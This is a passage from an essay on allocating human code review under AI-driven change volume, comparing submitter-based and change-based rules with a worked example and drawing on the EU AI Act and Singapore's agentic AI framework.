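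Releasing a change in stages helps much less when the harm can't be undone. If a faulty script deletes records for the first 1% of customers, those customers still lose their records. Deletions, payments and outgoing messages therefore need the right risk label before they happen, and are good candidates for a fixed rule that no model or submitter can override.

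## Combining the two kinds of rule when review time is short

Good labels and staged releases reduce the number of changes that need human review, but an organisation still has to decide who reviews the rest and how closely. Agents write changes faster than people can read them, so reviewers have less time for each change.

### How fast the work is growing

Diffs at Meta have become longer and more frequent. Adams and colleagues report that the diffs people land contain 105.9% more significant lines than a year earlier, on top of the 51% rise in diffs per developer. If both figures apply to the same diffs, each developer now gives reviewers about 3.1 times as much code. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and some large groups have thousands of diffs waiting.

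Anthropic's growth is steeper. According to Wang, about 2,500 changes a day landed in the company's main repository in May 2026, and more than 30,000 a day in September. When Anthropic introduced its AI review tool, it said code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year. The share of its pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% before the tool to 54% with it. Human reviewers had probably been missing a lot, although an AI reviewer may also comment on things a busy colleague would rightly ignore.

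More changes can mean more failures even if their quality stays the same. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that the software-monitoring company more than doubled the number of changes it merges on its busiest weekdays, and that incidents grew roughly in proportion.

Some teams cope better with the increase in pull requests. At Trellis (2026), merged pull requests per month rose 55% while human review comments rose only 19%, which the team takes as a sign that AI has not overwhelmed its reviewers. But that is about 23% fewer comments per pull request. Either the code needed fewer comments or the reviewers read it less closely, and Trellis says it needs more data to tell which.

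Public data from GitHub are just as hard to interpret. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that over half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share fell to about 14%, the usual rate for human-written ones. However, for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had prompted the agent. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

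### Two rules on the same 1,000 changes

An invented example shows how each kind of rule uses reviewers' time. A company makes 1,000 changes a week. Juniors submit 600, of which 4% are faulty, and seniors submit 400, of which 2% are faulty. In each group, 5% of changes are high-stakes, meaning that a fault takes up 100 hours of staff time. A fault in any other change takes up one hour. A review takes 15 minutes and catches half of the faults.

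Without review, the juniors' 30 high-stakes changes cause an expected loss of 30 × 0.04 × 100 = 120 hours a week, and the seniors' 20 cause 20 × 0.02 × 100 = 40 hours. The other 950 changes together add only 30.4 hours.

| Policy | Reviews a week | Expected loss (hours) | Loss plus review time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 190.4 | 190.4 |
| Review every junior's change | 600 | 119.0 | 269.0 |
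| Review every change | 1,000 | 95.2 | 345.2 |
| Review every high-stakes change | 50 | 110.4 | 122.9 |
| The same, with a second independent review if a junior submitted it | 80 | 80.4 | 100.4 |

The submitter-based rule prevents 71.4 hours of loss but takes 150 hours of reviewing, so on these numbers the company would be better off with no review. The change-based rule prevents 80 hours of loss and takes 12.5 hours of reviewing. If the company had time for only 50 reviews and used them on juniors' changes chosen at random, it would prevent about 6 hours of loss.

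The policy in the last row considers both who submitted a change and what it affects. It leaves a smaller loss than reviewing all 1,000 changes once because it uses reviews where they save more time. A first review saves 2 hours on a junior's high-stakes change and 1 hour on a senior's, and a second review of the junior's change saves another hour. A first review of a junior's ordinary change saves only 0.02 hours, or just over a minute. The submitter's rank therefore helps reviewers choose which high-stakes changes deserve more attention, but it helps very little in deciding whether to review an ordinary change.

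The example favors the submitter-based rule by assuming that juniors submit their full share of high-stakes changes. If seniors submitted all 50 high-stakes changes, the loss without review would be 131 hours. Reviewing all the juniors' changes would reduce it only to 119 hours, while reviewing the high-stakes changes would reduce it to 81.

### When labels fail or reviewers tire

The change-based rule needs someone to recognise high-stakes changes. If the labels miss 40% of them, the rule leaves a loss of 142.4 hours and the combined policy leaves 124.4, both worse than the 119.0 left by reviewing every junior's change. The two simple rules leave the same loss when the labels miss about 11% of high-stakes changes. Vercel's classifier is close to that rate, missing 7% to 8% of data-integrity and security changes.

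The best argument for a submitter-based rule is that a job title is easier to read than a risk label. But that rule takes 600 reviews, while the change-based rule takes 30 with labels that miss 40%. When review time is taken into account, the submitter-based rule is better only if a review takes less than about two and a half minutes, and few people can check a change properly that quickly.

The submitter-based rule also depends on a questionable assumption, that reviewers stay as careful on the six-hundredth change as on the fiftieth. If overload halves their catch rate to 25%, the rule leaves a loss of 154.7 hours, which is more than the change-based rule leaves when its labels are poor.

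Overload on this scale is plausible. Cortex's *A practical guide to risk-based code review* cites the Cisco study of 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code as evidence that reviewers catch far fewer defects above about 500 lines an hour, regardless of skill. Cortex sells tools for engineering teams and may benefit from overstating the problem, but this limit is more lenient than the 200 lines an hour mentioned earlier. At 500 lines an hour, a reviewer can cover 125 lines in 15 minutes. If the company in the example has ten senior engineers, each would spend 15 hours a week reviewing every change by a junior engineer, or an hour and a quarter reviewing only high-stakes changes. If the amount of code then grew as much as it may have at Meta, reviewing every junior engineer's changes would take each of them about 47 hours a week, and reviewing only high-stakes changes would take about 4.

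The second review also has to be independent. If the second reviewer catches only a quarter of the faults that the first one missed, the combined policy leaves a loss of 95.4 hours instead of 80.4. Two engineers who rely on the same AI summary of a change could easily miss the same faults. A different AI model may help, judging by paddo's logs.

### When the submitter is the better guide

A submitter-based rule works better when the stakes are similar for every change and fault rates differ sharply between submitters. If, in the same 1,000 changes, every fault causes a loss of 10 hours, and 10% of juniors' changes and 1% of seniors' are faulty, the loss without review is 640 hours. Reviewing the juniors' 600 changes reduces it to 340. A change-based rule could not distinguish between changes with equal stakes, and reviewing 600 chosen at random would reduce the loss only to 448.

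Each review of a junior's change now saves 30 minutes and takes 15, while a review of a senior's change saves 3. By the earlier test of whether a review saves more time than it takes, the company should review all of the juniors' changes and none of the seniors'.

These conditions could hold in a team that maintains a single payment service, where almost any fault could stop customers from paying. They could also hold in an open-source project that receives many changes from strangers, some of whom have never run the code. They are less likely to hold in a company that keeps everything from help pages to customer databases in one repository.

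Whichever fact better separates expensive changes from cheap ones, the author's experience or the system being changed, should count for more. In the first example, high-stakes faults cost 100 times as much as others, while juniors' changes are faulty only twice as often as seniors'. A junior's ordinary change would deserve review as much as a senior's high-stakes one only if juniors' changes were faulty 100 times as often. A company can find out which fact matters more in its own case by totaling a year of incident costs by the author's experience, then again by the system that failed, and dividing each total by the number of changes in that group.

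### The change sets the tier, and knowledge decides who reviews

Under the combined policy, a change is reviewed or not depending on its properties, and the submitter's rank affects only whether a second person reviews it too. The studies of faults and reviews suggest that familiarity with the particular code matters more than general experience, so an organisation could replace rank with how well the author and the reviewer know the code.

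| | Author knows the code well | Author is new to the code |
|---|---|---|
| Low-stakes change | Automated checks, with occasional audits | The same, with some reviews after the merge for teaching |
| High-stakes change | One reviewer who knows the affected code | That reviewer and a second, independent one |

A principal engineer who edits an unfamiliar billing system would need two reviewers under this rule, while a second-year engineer who maintains that system would need one.

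Assigning reviewers who know the file can reduce losses nearly as much as adding reviews. The earlier rough estimate from Chromium OS suggests that such a reviewer might catch 65% of harmful changes instead of 50%. At that rate, 50 reviews of high-stakes changes would leave a loss of 86.4 hours, compared with 80.4 hours for the combined policy with 80 reviews at the 50% rate. Using these reviewers for the combined policy's 80 reviews would leave 65.4 hours.

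Companies already use parts of this design. RADAR combines conditions on the change, the author and the bot's record. Anthropic's customer guide, *AI in the PR review loop*, describes a process in which every pull request gets the same set of AI review passes, and people judge whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable. The guide tells teams to make the repository require a code owner's approval. This is stricter than the Claude Code team's own process, in which some changes need no human approval. An organisation with little review time would probably do better to require the owner's approval only for changes in the high tier.

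Agarwal and colleagues provide some support for combining the two kinds of rule. They built a theory of how coding agents affect review from 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads, which they analysed with the help of a language model. They conclude that whether AI makes software better or worse depends on the expertise of the people involved and on how the team organises its reviews. The theory is a set of claims for others to test, and it rests on what practitioners write in public, some of which may be advertising or AI-generated text.

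The practitioners in that sample disagree about almost everything else. Some say review has become the bottleneck, while others would leave it entirely to AI reviewers. Many engineers enjoy writing code but not reviewing it, so some practitioners expect burnout as review takes time away from writing. A combined rule doesn't settle these arguments, but if it cuts a team's reviews from 600 a week to 80, the team has less reason to give up on human review.

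### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes a similar division for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and they must stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

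Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support those people, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The organisations remain free to organise their own staff. So the amount of oversight depends on the system's risk, and the people who provide it are chosen for their competence and authority.

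One provision of the Act closely resembles the combined policy. When a high-risk system remotely identifies someone from biometric data such as their face, at least two people must separately confirm the identification before an organisation acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. The type of decision triggers the second check, and the people checking need competence, training and authority, but the Act doesn't specify a rank.

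Authority is the requirement closest to seniority. An engineer who understands the payment code but can't hold back a release before a holiday lacks authority. But a company can give anyone that authority, and a senior title doesn't prove competence. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, criticises companies that point to an organisational chart as proof of proper oversight.

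Neither article applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, delayed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the sections that contain both articles. The amendment did not alter the wording on competence, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

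Most coding agents will probably fall outside these rules even then. The stand-alone category includes AI for hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An agent that edits a shop's checkout page is unlikely to qualify, so the Act gives most software teams an example of how to write such a rule, not a legal duty.

### Singapore's framework for agents

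Singapore's guidance is voluntary but much more relevant, because it deals specifically with agents. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* dates the framework's launch to January 2026 and notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The current version, 1.5, dates from May and was updated on 5 June.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, divides risk into impact and likelihood, much like L and p. Impact depends on factors such as the scope of the agent's actions, whether they are reversible, and what sensitive data the agent can reach. Likelihood depends on factors such as the agent's autonomy and the task's complexity. These lists aren't exhaustive, but neither includes the rank of the person using the agent.

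The framework recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, such as making payments or permanently deleting data. The approver needs expertise in the subject, and IMDA warns that people who build software by prompting an agent may not have the engineering knowledge to judge the code. IMDA also suggests tracking how often approvers reject or modify an action and how quickly they answer, since few rejections and fast answers can be signs of rubber-stamping.

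One of its case studies shows how a company can divide up the work. Dayos, a business-automation company, uses an agent to handle internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
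| 30% | Corrections to how systems exchange data | The agent proposes a fix, and a qualified engineer approves it |
| 10% | Releases to production, security and permission changes | People only |

Dayos sets the tier according to the change and requires a qualified engineer, of any rank, for the middle tier. Access requests may not belong in the lowest tier, where Dayos puts them because it considers them reversible. As in the billing case, someone with the wrong access could do lasting harm before anyone withdraws it, so the lowest tier should cover only harmless kinds of access.

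If nobody has time to review a dangerous action, that is a reason to block the agent from taking it, as Dayos does in its top tier. An organisation that instead moved the action into a lower tier would be judging the action's safety by how many reviewers it has.

### What juniors lose when seniors review only risky work

Code review is also meant to build shared context and understanding across the team, according to Wang. A rule that sends only high-stakes changes to people could undermine that purpose. In the worked example, juniors submit 600 changes a week and would get human comments on only 30 of them. The rest would merge after automated checks, so a junior could repeat a poor but harmless habit for months.

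IMDA warns that agents are taking over the entry-level tasks from which new staff usually learn, and that people may forget how to do critical work by hand. It advises organisations to identify the core skills of each job and give staff enough training and exposure to maintain those skills. This advice is particularly relevant to an organisation that picks reviewers for their knowledge of the code, since it will need replacements with that knowledge when those reviewers leave.

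Reviewing every change that juniors make takes many hours, and fewer reviews might do as much good. The company could add 30 teaching reviews of ordinary changes each week, which would take 7.5 hours. These reviews would catch almost nothing of value, but they might teach juniors to make fewer faults. Under the combined policy, juniors' faults still cause 52.8 hours of loss a week, so reducing their fault rate from 4% to 3% would save 13.2 hours a week. The reviews would save as much time as they take if the rate fell to about 3.4%. It is unknown whether 30 reviews a week would achieve this, but a company could find out by starting with half of its juniors and comparing their faults with the others' after six months.

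A teaching review can happen after the merge, so it doesn't delay the change. The junior and the reviewer can also choose a change worth discussing. Juniors can sit in on reviews of high-stakes changes too. A junior who reads a database migration alongside its owner sees which questions the owner asks and learns code they may later have to review. The junior's approval shouldn't count as the second independent review, because someone following the owner's reasoning is likely to miss what the owner misses.
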